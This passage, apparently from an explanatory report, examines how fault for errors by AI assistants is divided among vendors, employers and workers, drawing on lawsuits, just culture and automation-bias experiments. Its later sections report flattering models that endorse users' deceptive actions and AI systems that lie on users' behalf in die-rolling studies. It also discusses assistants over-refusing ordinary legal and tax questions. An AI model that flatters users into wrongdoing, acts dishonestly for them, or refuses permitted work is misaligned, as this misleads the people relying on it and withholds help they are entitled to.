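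When Kalish's article appeared on 9 October 2026, the court had not decided whether to dismiss the case. The interference claim looks difficult even on Nippon's own account, because Dela Torre turned to ChatGPT only after telling her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. Nippon has a better argument that ChatGPT gave her the means, since she had no legal training and could hardly have produced so many filings without it. But that would not by itself show that the vendor intended the breach.

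Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* presents Nippon's dispute with OpenAI as a product liability case about ChatGPT's design. But Nippon did not bring a product liability claim, and its legal costs are the kind of financial loss that product liability law usually doesn't cover.

Dela Torre's situation also differed greatly from that of a worker who follows advice on the job. She was pursuing her own dispute, no employer had given her the tool, and a lawyer had already advised her correctly. Suppose a purchasing manager asks the company's assistant whether she can end a supply contract early, and it wrongly tells her that she can. The supplier can sue her employer for breach of contract without proving anyone's intent. Because the supplier has little reason to pursue the vendor, the vendor's share matters only if the employer tries to recover its loss. A win for Nippon would help that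 employer mainly if the court treated OpenAI as responsible for ChatGPT's answers in general. A ruling based on licensing would matter only where the bad advice was legal advice.

### How vendors can answer

Vendors can fairly object that a general-purpose assistant does not know each company's policies. A buyer whose employer limits gifts to £50 might ask a public chatbot whether she may accept a £200 hamper. The vendor has a good defence if the chatbot does not know the limit, but a poor one if it invents a limit of £250, because the vendor could have designed it to ask for the policy. The objection is weaker still for a product that searches the employer's own documents, and it does not apply to public rules such as tax deadlines.

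OpenAI has made a related argument in a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A vendor can much more plausibly claim not to know one user's secret plan than not to know that most companies have rules about gifts.

Users also leave out facts. An HR officer might ask whether she can dismiss someone on probation without mentioning that the employee is pregnant. If the assistant correctly answers the question she asked, most of the fault is hers. But an employment lawyer would have asked about the circumstances, and a vendor that sells an assistant for HR work should expect users not to know which facts matter. The chat record usually shows what the user disclosed. In Nippon's case, Dela Torre allegedly told ChatGPT about both the settlement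 and the closed lawsuit, so OpenAI would struggle to blame missing facts.

A third defence is that the worker's choice breaks the causal chain between the advice and the harm. OpenAI makes a similar argument against Nippon, saying that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). As a general rule, this defence would excuse anyone who gives bad advice, because advice can only cause harm through someone's choice. Misrepresentation law exists to compensate people who chose to rely on what they were told. Courts usually ask whether the person's response was foreseeable, and it is easily foreseeable that a clerk will file a form on the date the assistant gave her. The defence is much stronger when the clerk backdates a form knowing she should not, because the decision to break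 the rule is then her own.

The last objection is that vendors liable for every wrong answer might make their assistants refuse questions about tax, employment and contracts, including the many they would have answered correctly. A clerk who gets no answer may guess, and a small business may have no adviser to ask instead. This is a serious argument against liability for all errors, but a weak one against liability for errors the vendor knew about or would have found with reasonable testing.

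Vendors can also respond to legal risk without changing the answers their products give. In a complaint filed in March 2026, Nippon alleges that OpenAI amended its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but that ChatGPT still provides legal help to anyone who asks. If that is right, the amendment shifted responsibility towards users without making them any less likely to receive bad advice.

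## The case for dividing fault and for protecting those who report

Suppose an accounting firm's AI assistant gives a clerk an outdated deadline for claiming tax relief, and a client loses $100,000 as a result. The vendor knew about the error and hadn't fixed it. The firm had never tested the assistant on deadlines, and the clerk skipped a check the firm had trained her to make. Any of the three could have prevented the loss, so it would be arbitrary to blame only one.

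Comparative fault divides responsibility into percentages, mainly to decide who pays. Just culture, a safety practice from aviation and medicine, concerns how an employer should treat the worker. It reserves punishment for reckless conduct so that people report their mistakes instead of hiding them. The two ideas are compatible, since the firm could pay much of the client's loss and still decide not to discipline the clerk.

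### Splitting the $100,000

Suppose a jury puts 40% of the fault on the vendor, 40% on the accounting firm and 20% on the clerk. Assume the client did nothing wrong and can sue all three.

Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share: $40,000 from the vendor, $40,000 from the firm and $20,000 from the clerk. If the clerk can pay nothing, the client recovers only $80,000.

If the clerk was doing her job, vicarious liability makes the firm liable for her share as well as its own, so it owes $60,000. The client can then recover everything from the two companies and has little reason to pursue the clerk, although she remains legally liable.

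Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $100,000 from any one of them. Whoever pays can then claim the others' shares from them, which is called contribution. If the vendor pays everything, it can claim $60,000 from the firm, but it may never collect it if the firm is bankrupt. The rule moves the risk of a bankrupt defendant from the client to the other defendants.

| Rule | Most the client can collect from the vendor | From the firm | From the clerk | Client's shortfall if the clerk cannot pay |
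|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Proportionate liability, with the clerk's share added to the firm's | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | None |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |

The client cannot collect more than $100,000 in total. In theory, joint and several liability is the most dangerous rule for the clerk, who could owe five times her share, but few claimants would choose to collect from the poorest defendant.

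Many American states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the jump in liability at that point a "liability cliff" in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. Pennsylvania's threshold is 60%. The firm's own 40% falls short, but adding the clerk's 20% brings it to exactly 60%, which is enough. The client can then collect $100,000 from the firm instead of $40,000.

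### *Spencer v. Johnson*

A Pennsylvania appeal court did this addition in *Spencer v. Johnson* (Panella, 2021). A Philadelphia union had given a company car to an employee, Tina Johnson, because she was on call around the clock. In October 2014 her husband, who was drunk and had no valid licence, drove it into Keith Spencer, a pedestrian who was crossing lawfully. Spencer suffered permanent brain injuries.

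The jury awarded Spencer almost $13 million. It put 36% of the fault on the husband, who had driven drunk, 19% on Tina Johnson and 45% on the union, which had no written policy on its cars and barely monitored their use. The trial judge ordered the union to pay only its 45%, about $5.8 million before interest. The appeal court thought the jury could have found that Johnson was acting within her job, even on a family visit, because she had to keep the car nearby in case the union called. It added her 19% to the union's 45%, and the total of 64% passed the threshold, so Spencer could collect the entire award from the union, including the husband's share. Adding Johnson's 19%, worth about $2.5 million, increased what the union might have to pay by about $7.1 million.

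Nobody had asked the jury whether Johnson was acting within the scope of her job. The court resolved the doubt in Spencer's favour because the union could have requested that question but didn't. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court may soon address how specific a jury's findings must be. According to Duane Morris' *Pennsylvania Supreme Court to Review Issues Regarding Vicarious Liability* (2026), it agreed in July 2026 to hear a hospital's appeal against a $182.7 million award. One issue is whether the hospital can be vicariously liable when the jury never found a particular member of staff at fault. The ruling could matter in cases of bad AI advice, because one employee may have set up the assistant, another approved it and a third acted on its advice.

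The judges in Spencer's case gave a second reason. They thought the 60% threshold applies only when the victim's own carelessness is at issue, so a blameless victim can collect full damages from any defendant, however small its share of the fault. Farrell (2024), in *Reshaping Applicability of The Pennsylvania Fair Share Act*, notes that this part of the opinion was arguably not binding, but that Pennsylvania courts have treated it as binding. In Farrell's example, a hospital that is 5% at fault for a $10 million injury may have to pay the full $10 million if the patient is blameless, but only $500,000 if the patient is 1% at fault. Spencer's case reportedly settled, according to Tort Talk's *Corrected Link to Fair Share Act Decision by the Pennsylvania Superior Court* (2021), so the state's highest court never reviewed the judges' interpretation.

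### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between the developers and deployers of an automated system "based on their relative fault for the violation". This rule, in section 6-1-1707, applies to lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law when the system materially influenced a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law covers decisions from 1 January 2027 onwards and replaces the state's earlier AI Act, which never came into force.

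If a recruiter follows a screening tool's recommendations and unlawfully rejects older applicants, the court would divide fault between the vendor that built the tool and the employer that used it. The section gives the recruiter no separate share. The employer is the deployer, meaning the person or company doing business in the state that puts the system into use, so the recruiter's carelessness would presumably count as the employer's.

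The vendor is liable under this section only if the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor had, for example, intended, marketed or agreed to. The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves in place whatever existing law allows. It voids contract terms that make one company cover the other's liability for the other's own part in the discrimination. An employer's promise to reimburse the vendor's share would therefore usually be unenforceable, although either company could still buy insurance. The law makes an exception for a vendor that met its disclosure duties and whose customer used the tool for an unintended purpose.

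The rule would not help the accounting firm's client, because a missed tax deadline is not discrimination. It also may not cover a recruiter who asks a general chatbot whom to reject. The law excludes conversational tools that are not marketed or set up for such decisions, if their acceptable-use terms forbid that use.

The law's start date had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed it in *A view from DC* on 20 November, but the state may not be able to enforce the law straight away. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier Act, and LawFuel reports that the resulting suspension of enforcement extends to the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that enforcement was still suspended in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained for the U.S.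 Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general had offered businesses only a non-binding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". These disputes mainly concern the duties the attorney general enforces. The fault rule applies to discrimination claims under older laws, so it could matter from January even if state enforcement remains suspended.

### Whether anyone can set the percentages

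A figure such as 20% looks more exact than it is. In Spencer's case, both Johnson and the union complained that the drunk driver had received only 36% of the fault. The main facts of the crash were undisputed, but no formula could have settled how to divide the fault. Near a threshold, a difference of one percentage point can determine whether a defendant owes 59% of the loss or all of it.

The evidence is often worse in cases involving AI advice. If nobody kept a record of what the clerk asked and saw, the percentages of fault will depend heavily on memory. Jurors may also give the worker blame that belongs elsewhere. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors often shifted blame from the AI to its user or the victim once they learned that software cannot bear legal fault.

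Better records would help. Colorado will require deployers to keep records for at least three years after a decision, but the act's examples are version numbers, change logs and the like, not the recommendation the worker saw. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends that doctors write down why they accepted or rejected a system's advice, giving a reason other than that the system gave it. This is sensible for a few serious decisions a day, but an insurance handler with 90 claims to process would soon type the same sentence into every file.

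Courts could also hold missing records against the company that should have kept them. The appeal court did something similar in Spencer's case when it held an unclear verdict form against the union. This rule would give employers and vendors a reason to save the assistant's answers, and it would protect the clerk, who usually has no control over what the system stores.

Dividing responsibility might also leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes this worry in medicine, where doctors who share responsibility with developers and hospitals may feel less accountable and check the AI's recommendations less carefully. The same could happen in an office if the clerk assumes the firm has tested the assistant, while the firm assumes the clerk checks every date.

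But holding one person responsible for a mistake can also give everyone else who influences the decision less reason to prevent it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 13 that kept responsibility with the clinician. Two papers pointed out that vendors, developers and the people who design the workflow increasingly influence the decision.

A $40,000 bill for a specific failure is less likely to encourage people to wait for each other than a vague statement that "responsibility is shared," which probably does. The accounting firm can also divide the work in advance by naming a manager to test the assistant after each update and telling clerks which dates to confirm. If a deadline is still wrong, it will be easier to see who skipped a step.

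### Just culture and the substitution test

After the crash, Tina Johnson told the union that the car had been impounded over unpaid parking tickets. According to Panella, the union learned the truth several days later, when police officers came to its office. Dividing fault by percentage does nothing to discourage this kind of concealment and may encourage it, because a worker who admits a mistake gives the other side evidence for increasing her share of the fault.

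Just culture tries to make it safer for staff to be honest about errors. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted*, write that in hospitals it aims to examine both organisational and individual causes of harm so that staff do not repeat errors.

The usual version, which the American engineer and lawyer David Marx promoted in hospitals, distinguishes three kinds of conduct. An honest error is a slip or misjudgement by someone who did not realise they were taking a risk. The employer supports the worker and looks for what made the error likely. A risky habit is a shortcut the worker takes because they have stopped noticing the danger or wrongly think it is justified. The employer coaches the worker and removes whatever rewarded the shortcut. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk without good reason, and it can justify punishment.

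The size of the loss does not determine the category. If two clerks skip the same check out of habit and only one of them costs a client money, both should get coaching. A court would treat them differently, because only one client has a loss to claim.

Neil Johnston proposed the substitution test for aviation, and the psychologist James Reason popularised it as a way to recognise an honest error. The investigator imagines a colleague with similar training in the worker's place, knowing only what the worker knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same, punishing the worker achieves little, because the next person in the job is likely to make the same mistake.

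In the case of the buyer whose company's AI assistant misstated the gift limit, her employer could actually run the test by showing ten other buyers the same answer, without telling them it is wrong, and counting how many would accept the £200 hamper. If eight would, she made an honest error and the company should correct the assistant.

The test has a weakness, because everyone in an office may be careless in the same way. Suppose the company had trained its buyers to look up the written policy for any gift over £100, and most of them had stopped bothering. Eight out of ten might still accept the hamper, but this time the cause is a risky habit. The result is still useful because it shows that the company should coach the whole team and perhaps make the policy easier to find. It would be unfair to discipline only the buyer whose hamper came to light.

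The insurance handler who approved a recommendation despite a warning that it might be out of date is harder to classify. If he understood the warning and went ahead anyway to finish early, he was reckless. But if the same warning had appeared on every claim for a year and had never mattered, he may have stopped reading it, a risky habit that his employer helped to create. A log can show that the warning was on his screen, but not whether he read it.

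Just culture is more lenient here than Lapointe's test for ordinary discipline, which can allow punishment for skipping a required check.

### Evidence that protection increases reporting

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment for mistakes they reported promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence. In the first year of the new system, Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before.

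An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but protection from punishment may not explain all of it. The same law made reporting compulsory, allowed penalties for staff who failed to report, and kept the reports confidential. The figures cover one organisation before and after the change and include no similar organisation that kept the old rules for comparison. More reports also do not mean that more accidents were prevented or that controllers made more mistakes than before.

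Hospital studies have often used designs that cannot settle the matter either. *From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) assessed staff nurses' silence and error reporting before and after a just culture programme for head nurses at a hospital in Cairo, but had no comparison group. *Just culture and its influence on nurse interns' willingness to report* (Dwidar, Fakhry and Abdel-Hamed, 2025) surveyed 163 trainee nurses at five Egyptian university hospitals about their willingness to report near misses. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether a fairer workplace made the trainees more willing, and trainees who say they are willing to report may not do so.

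*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, found the same gap. None of its 44 studies measured, as a main outcome, how often staff reported incidents after their organisation had responded to earlier ones. One study of Romanian nurses found that those who rated their hospital's safety culture higher were more likely to apologise to patients or families after something went wrong. But that was also a survey, and apologising is different from telling a manager.

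Staff probably report more when reporting is safe, confidential and expected of them, but nobody can say how much of the effect comes from the safety. Offices that use AI assistants also differ from control towers, because a saved chat may already contain the wrong answer, so an investigator can find it without the worker's help. But someone still has to notice that the answer was wrong, and the worker who followed it is often the first to find out.

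### What protection should leave out

A worker might exploit a rule like this by following any convenient answer and reporting it as soon as someone notices. Just culture does not protect reckless conduct, so an employer would not have to accept this. The American system for pilots is stricter. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years. An employer could similarly protect a clerk who promptly reports a wrong deadline, but not one who keeps ignoring the same instruction after coaching.

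A bigger difficulty is who decides whether conduct was a risky habit or recklessness. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has pressed this point, because people can disagree about the distinction and the person deciding may have an interest in the result. The manager who set the quota of 90 claims a day should not decide whether a handler was reckless to hurry. A reviewer from another department would be better, but would still work for the same company.

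An employer's promise of protection also does not bind a regulator or a professional body, so a lawyer who files invented citations could keep her job and still face a fine. The promise usually doesn't keep a report out of court either. If the clerk at the accounting firm writes, "I didn't check the date", the vendor may use the sentence to argue that she and her firm bear more of the fault. The firm's lawyers might therefore advise staff to put nothing in writing. A 2005 federal law partly solves this problem for American hospitals by shielding certain safety reports from use in lawsuits, but most offices have no equivalent protection.

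## Could the worker have caught the bad advice?

How much a worker is at fault, and how fair it is to discipline her, depend heavily on whether she could have caught the error. People who hold the worker responsible usually assume that ordinary care would have been enough, while people who call her a moral crumple zone assume that it would not. Researchers can partly settle this with experiments in which they plant a known error and count how many people find it.

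### What catching an error takes

To catch an error, a worker needs the knowledge to judge the AI's answer, the time to check it and the power to refuse it. She also needs a reason to doubt that particular answer. The payroll clerk whose AI assistant gives the wrong tax deadline might have one if the answer cites no source or the date differs from last year's. A worker who serves as a moral crumple zone has too little knowledge, time and power.

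A clerk who checks every answer doesn't need a warning sign to catch a wrong one, but checking 100 answers at three minutes each takes five hours. Most offices therefore rely on staff to notice which answers look wrong, which is difficult because an AI assistant's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed problems it didn't flag, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though these contradicted their training and accurate instrument readings. Psychologists call following a wrong recommendation an error of commission,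 and a worker who follows bad advice into a violation makes the same kind of error.

Skipping a check can be a rational response to the job as well as a sign of bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much of a task to give to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. Because the worker bears the effort of checking while the employer cares about the outcome, even an unbiased worker may check less than the employer would like. In the model, a tiny difference in the ability to check can lead one clerk to check carefully and another hardly at all.

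This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing real clerks. But in slides about the model, Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, where the AI was less accurate. If that is common, many workers check the advice least on the tasks where it is most likely to be wrong.

### Managers reviewing the same documents under different labels

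In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers review a document less carefully when they believe an "AI employee" wrote it. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance and invited them back about a week later for an experiment. Of these, 857 returned, and the researchers analysed results from the 813 who passed an attention check.

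HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups. They told the first group that the managers themselves had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told the other two that an employee who reported to the manager had written them, either ALEX-3, an AI, or Alex, a human. The documents were the same for all three groups within each profession.

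On average, the labels made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. However, the "AI employee" label had a noticeable effect among the 23% of surveyed managers whose organisations list AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

| Measure | No AI agents on chart: result with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label | AI agents on chart: result with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
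|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.49 | +0.02 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of planted errors caught | 42% | +2 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 62% | +1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability managers assigned to the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

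The F1 score combines recall, the share of planted errors that a manager caught, and precision, the share of the manager's flags that were correct. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A manager who catches four of ten errors and raises two false alarms has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 score of 0.5.

In their March 2026 draft, Wiles and colleagues report the fall of 0.07 from 0.44 as a 16% drop in "error detection". HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same figure for the version they published in July, again only for managers whose organisations list AI agents. Heil's (2026) blog post *Putting AI on the Org Chart* gives 17%, but seems to be about a later version.

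The 18% in some accounts comes from a Harvard Business Review article by members of the research team. BCG, the consulting firm where three of the four researchers work, writes in its summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, that managers "identified 18% fewer errors". This most likely refers to recall alone, which fell by about 19% in the March draft, with the small gap due to a revision or a slightly different calculation. Both BCG's summary and Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, leave out that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. This omission is more misleading than the difference between 16% and 18%, because most managers in the experiment did no worse with the "AI employee" label.

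The subgroup result is fairly weak. If 23% of the 713 managers with an accuracy score were in the subgroup, there were only about 55 for each label. Heil notes that this was not the main subgroup comparison the researchers had planned. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the plan's public registration, does list error detection and requests for further review as outcomes. The shift in accountability is less certain than the fall in accuracy because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Organisations that put AI agents on their organisation charts also tend to be larger, although the researchers found no similar pattern when they compared managers by company size, industry or daily AI use.

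The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had "recently started using" it, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It is reasonable to trust someone's work more after six months without trouble. But the difference in time cannot be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not review his work less accurately.

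Some managers talk about AI agents as if the agents could be at fault. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation named its agent Kevin and who describes errors by saying "Kevin made a mistake". Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers who asked for a second review were "passing the buck". That seems a little harsh, because the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them for asking when they had caught more. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label improved the match between managers' requests and their actual performance by about 17 percentage points. They checked less well but were more likely to ask for help when they needed it. The experiment did not include the second review, so we don't know from it whether the final documents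 would have been worse.

The results in the "AI tool" group may matter more for blame than the effect of the label. The managers in this group were experienced and reviewed such documents as part of their jobs, and their task was to find errors. They caught only about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of their flags marked things that were not errors. Managers who thought a human had written the documents did about equally well. The 20-minute limit probably made the task harder than a normal review, and nobody's job depended on the result. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that a competent person who reads a document will usually find its errors.

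### Professionals who receive wrong answers

Experiments with doctors are closer to asking for advice than to reviewing a draft. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations when making their diagnoses. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct recommendations.

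The experiment did not show how the doctors would have done without ChatGPT. The advice also contained errors much more often than a hospital would accept, which may have made some doctors suspicious. If so, each error might have been more likely to mislead them had errors been rarer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how often specialists resist a wrong suggestion by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced did so about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

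Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. An employer could hardly expect a new clerk to do better. However, a radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image, while the payroll clerk can look up the deadline on the tax authority's website. With many office errors, the difficulty is in suspecting a mistake, since it is then easy to confirm.

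### Freedom to override the assistant

A worker who suspects an error may still follow the advice if overriding it seems risky. IBM (2026), with the research firm Oxford Economics, surveyed 1,500 chief human resources officers, and 41% believed that employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI outputs. IBM also polled 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries between April and June 2026, and 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong.

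Where the HR chief at least shared responsibility for choosing which decisions stayed with humans, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI recommendations, compared with 43% where HR only gave advice.

The survey is decent evidence that many workers expect to take the blame and many are reluctant to overrule an AI system. It cannot show how often employers punish workers, or whether the workers they blame deserve it. Companies that give HR more authority may also have better managers, so the gap between 76% and 43% does not prove that the added authority makes workers feel safer. IBM surveyed employees and HR chiefs separately, and did not explain in its announcement how it matched the two surveys.

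IBM also sells AI systems and advice on introducing them, so it benefits if companies decide they need to redesign their work. The figures may still be right, but IBM chose both the questions and which results to publicise.

It also found that 80% of the HR chiefs said AI creates "invisible" work for employees, such as validating recommendations and fixing mistakes. Clerks whose quotas leave no time for this work are in much the same position as the handler with 90 claims a day.

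### Advice to break a rule

Sometimes a worker can see that the advice is wrong and follows it anyway, like a clerk who backdates a tax form because an AI assistant suggested it. In such cases, the relevant evidence is about whether such advice makes people more willing to break rules.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked people to roll a die in private and report the result, paying them more for higher numbers. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied. Before reporting, some participants read advice, written by either a person or a language model, that encouraged honesty or dishonesty.

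Participants who read dishonest advice lied more than those who read none, while honest advice did not reduce lying. AI advice had about the same effect as human advice, and telling participants which kind they were reading made no difference. This last result suggests that a label like the one on the Meta agent's post does little to protect people from bad advice, at least when they profit from following it.

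A worker might use the experiment as a partial excuse, since dishonest AI advice seems to tempt people who would otherwise have been honest. But human advice had the same effect, which is a reason to treat the two excuses alike, and few people would excuse a clerk for backdating a form because a colleague recommended it. The effect also supports giving some of the blame to whoever supplied the advice. The setting was artificial, however, because the lies earned small sums and nobody risked a job.

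A later paper by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), used similar die-rolling tasks to study people who let an AI system lie for them. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five stayed honest. The vague goal let them profit from a false report without making it themselves. A worker could do something similar by asking an assistant for "a way to make the deadline work" and adopting whatever it suggests.

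Assistants may also fail to warn people who are already inclined to do wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Personal conflicts are not company rules, and newer models may behave differently. But a manager who asks whether she can delay reporting a safety problem needs an assistant that will disagree with her, because an agreeable one won't give the warning that a cautious colleague might.

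### Rare errors in better assistants

As assistants improve, workers will see fewer errors and will probably catch a smaller share of them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. The participants missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

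Dell'Acqua (2022) found a similar effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time on each application, accepted the AI's recommendations more readily, and judged applications less accurately than those with a lower-quality AI. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, although this need not happen if the AI is good enough.

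A more accurate assistant can be good for customers and still make it harder to justify blaming the worker for any particular error. Suppose an old assistant gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and its users catch 60% of the errors, so 20 get through. A new assistant gets two wrong, but by now hardly anyone checks, so users catch only 10% and about two get through. The office has about a tenth as many mistakes as before, but when one causes a violation, 90% of workers would have missed it, up from 40% with the old assistant.

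It may also become reasonable to check less. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a three-minute check costs £1.50 of a clerk's time and always finds the error. If the assistant is wrong once in 20 answers, the check is worth making whenever a mistake would cost more than £30. If it is wrong once in 500, the threshold rises to £750. A clerk could then reasonably rely on the assistant's answer about a £50 late fee, but she should still check a deadline that carries a £5,000 penalty.

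Employers can counter fading attention. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A company could plant an occasional wrong answer among its assistant's answers and correct it before anyone acts on it. This would also show the company roughly how many errors its staff catch, which it should want to know before it blames a worker for missing one.

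### Blaming one worker for an error most would miss

Under the substitution test, an error is honest if most careful clerks would also have missed it. Punishing the clerk who happened to receive it mostly punishes bad luck.

Courts do not excuse carelessness merely because it is common. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. The court held their owners liable even though many other tugs had no radio either, because, in Learned Hand's view, a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. But a radio was cheap and would have brought the storm warning in time, so the comparison fits clerks who all neglect a quick check of the tax authority's website better than clerks who read a 60-page contract carefully and still fail to see that the assistant has misunderstood one clause.

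A civil claim can also depend on how likely the check was to catch the error. In the English case *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital carelessly failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury, but there was a 75% chance that he would have become disabled even with prompt treatment. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the disability because the delay had probably not caused it. If a clerk skips a review that had only a 41% chance of finding the error, a client would have the same difficulty proving that the clerk's carelessness caused the loss. In a real case, the court would need evidence about the particular error rather than an average such as 41%, because some errors are much easier to spot than others.

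If the claim against the worker failed, a vicarious claim against her employer would fail too. The client could still argue that the employer itself was careless to rely on human review when it had reason to know that the review would miss most errors.

An employer can discipline a worker without proving that the worker's lapse caused the violation, so it can still warn a clerk for skipping a required check that probably would not have caught the bad advice.

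Wiles told HCAMag that every AI agent should have a human owner who is responsible for what it does wrong. Naming an owner might stop managers from treating an error as Kevin's problem. But if the owner is supposed to catch errors that most people miss, the company has mainly decided in advance whom to blame. It makes more sense to give the owner tasks a person can reliably do, such as recording the errors staff report and switching the agent off when there are too many.

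## Where people place blame when they judge such cases

A clerk who misses an error that most careful colleagues would also have missed may still be blamed, because the people judging her already know the answer was wrong. Elish based her idea of the moral crumple zone on accidents and press coverage. Researchers in four projects have since asked members of the public to judge particular cases, and the results give a rough idea of whether observers blame whoever had control.

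### Acting on a machine's recommendation

The oldest of these projects, Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, dates from 2021, before most offices had AI assistants. It asked 130 Americans eligible for jury service about a bail decision. In the story, a court's AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a young Black man charged with assault, when about $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge had to review the case and could treat the recommendation as only one factor, but judges in that court rarely departed from the AI's recommendations, and this judge followed it. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the court dismissed the charges. Researchers who audited the court later suspected racial bias.

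Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 37.6. The half who read a version in which a human expert made the same recommendation averaged 46.8, close to an even split. Avery uses the term "fumble bias" for the tendency to put too much fault on a person who takes over from a machine.

The bias looked much stronger in an experiment about semi-autonomous cars. Thirty people read 16 crash reports in which the AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. Their ratings averaged 12.5 on a similar scale, and no report averaged 28 or more, although some gave the driver only moments to react. The average was also 12.5 in a second group of 30, who could blame the AI's developers instead of the AI, and 15.4 in a third group of 30, who could blame the company that created it.

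Claiming that people blame the human too much requires knowing how much blame the human deserves, and an even split is not obviously fair. The judge had a duty to review the case, and some of the drivers had held the wheel for half an hour. The comparison between the AI and the human expert is better evidence, because the judge did the same thing in both versions. But a single scale cannot show whether participants blamed the judge more or the adviser less, a difference that would matter to an employee facing dismissal.

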